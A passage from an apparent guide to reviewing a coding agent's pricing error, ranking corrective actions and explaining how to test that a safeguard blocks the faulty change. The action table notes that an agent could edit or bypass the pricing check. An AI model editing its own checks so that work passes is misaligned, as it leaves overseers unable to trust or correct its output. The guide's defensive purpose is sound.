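| Add a test that expects $72 | Intermediate | Runs automatically, but covers only one price, and the agent could edit it | Checkout engineer, two days |
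| Block any pricing change whose results differ from the policy formula, and run the same check on live orders | Stronger | Covers combinations that nobody listed | Head of the checkout team, one week |
| Remove the agent's permission to edit or bypass the pricing check | Stronger | Works whatever the agent concludes about the check | Access administrator, one week |

The ranking is a rule of thumb adapted from worker safety, and nobody has measured these effects for coding agents. A strong action also helps only if it fits the cause. Removing the agent's permission is a strong action, but it only protects the pricing check, and the check still has to catch the wrong price. The new line of instructions is still worth adding because it takes a minute and may help while the team builds the stronger safeguards. The hospital guide allows weaker actions as temporary measures but calls for at least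 one stronger or intermediate action from every review.

The strength of human review depends on how it is done. The hospital guide ranks it as a weaker action if one person calculates a drug dose and another checks it, but as an intermediate one if two nurses calculate the dose independently. Similarly, a reviewer who reads the agent's addition may find it reasonable, while one who first works out $72 from the policy will notice that $70 is wrong. The strength of Amazon's mandatory peer review also depends on what reviewers do before they approve access. Jarmak adds that a review controls a change only if a rejection stops it. Some systems record the rejection and let the change continue.

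An agent can write the test or the blocking rule, but a person should be responsible for each action. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement advises against giving this responsibility to a committee, because sharing it makes the work less likely to get done. The owner also needs the authority to make the change, so if the checkout engineer can't alter the agent's permissions, that action should go to someone who can.

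### Checking that an action worked

The Institute for Healthcare Improvement distinguishes process measures, which confirm that people carried out an action, from outcome measures, which show whether it helped. If a hospital introduces technology to encourage hand cleaning, a process measure might be that staff cleaned their hands in 95 of 100 observed encounters, and an outcome measure might be a 20% fall in infections. For the shop, a process measure could be that the pricing check ran on every pricing change merged in the following month.

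Waiting to see whether the fault returns is a slow way to test whether the new rule works. Suppose similar faults used to occur twice a year on average. Even if the rule did nothing, the shop would have a 61% chance of seeing none in the next three months (*e*^−0.5). It would need about 18 months without one to be 95% confident that the rate had fallen.

Resubmitting the original faulty change in a copy of production shows the same day whether the pricing check blocks it, as it should. *AIR* (2026), which describes an automatic system for responding to agents' incidents, uses a similar standard. The system writes a new rule after an incident, and the rule counts as effective only if it prevents the same incident in future runs.

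As with the alarm tests, the shop should also try other wrong prices and a correct one.

The shop should then repeat the 20 reruns with every new safeguard in place and record how often the agent makes the mistake and how often the rule blocks it. If the agent adds the percentages in three runs and the rule blocks all three, the rule has worked but the new instruction hasn't fully worked. If all 20 runs are correct, the reruns don't test the rule, so the shop has to rely on the faulty changes it submitted deliberately.

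If the original faulty change gets through in any later test, the shop should reopen the postmortem and find out what disabled the safeguard.
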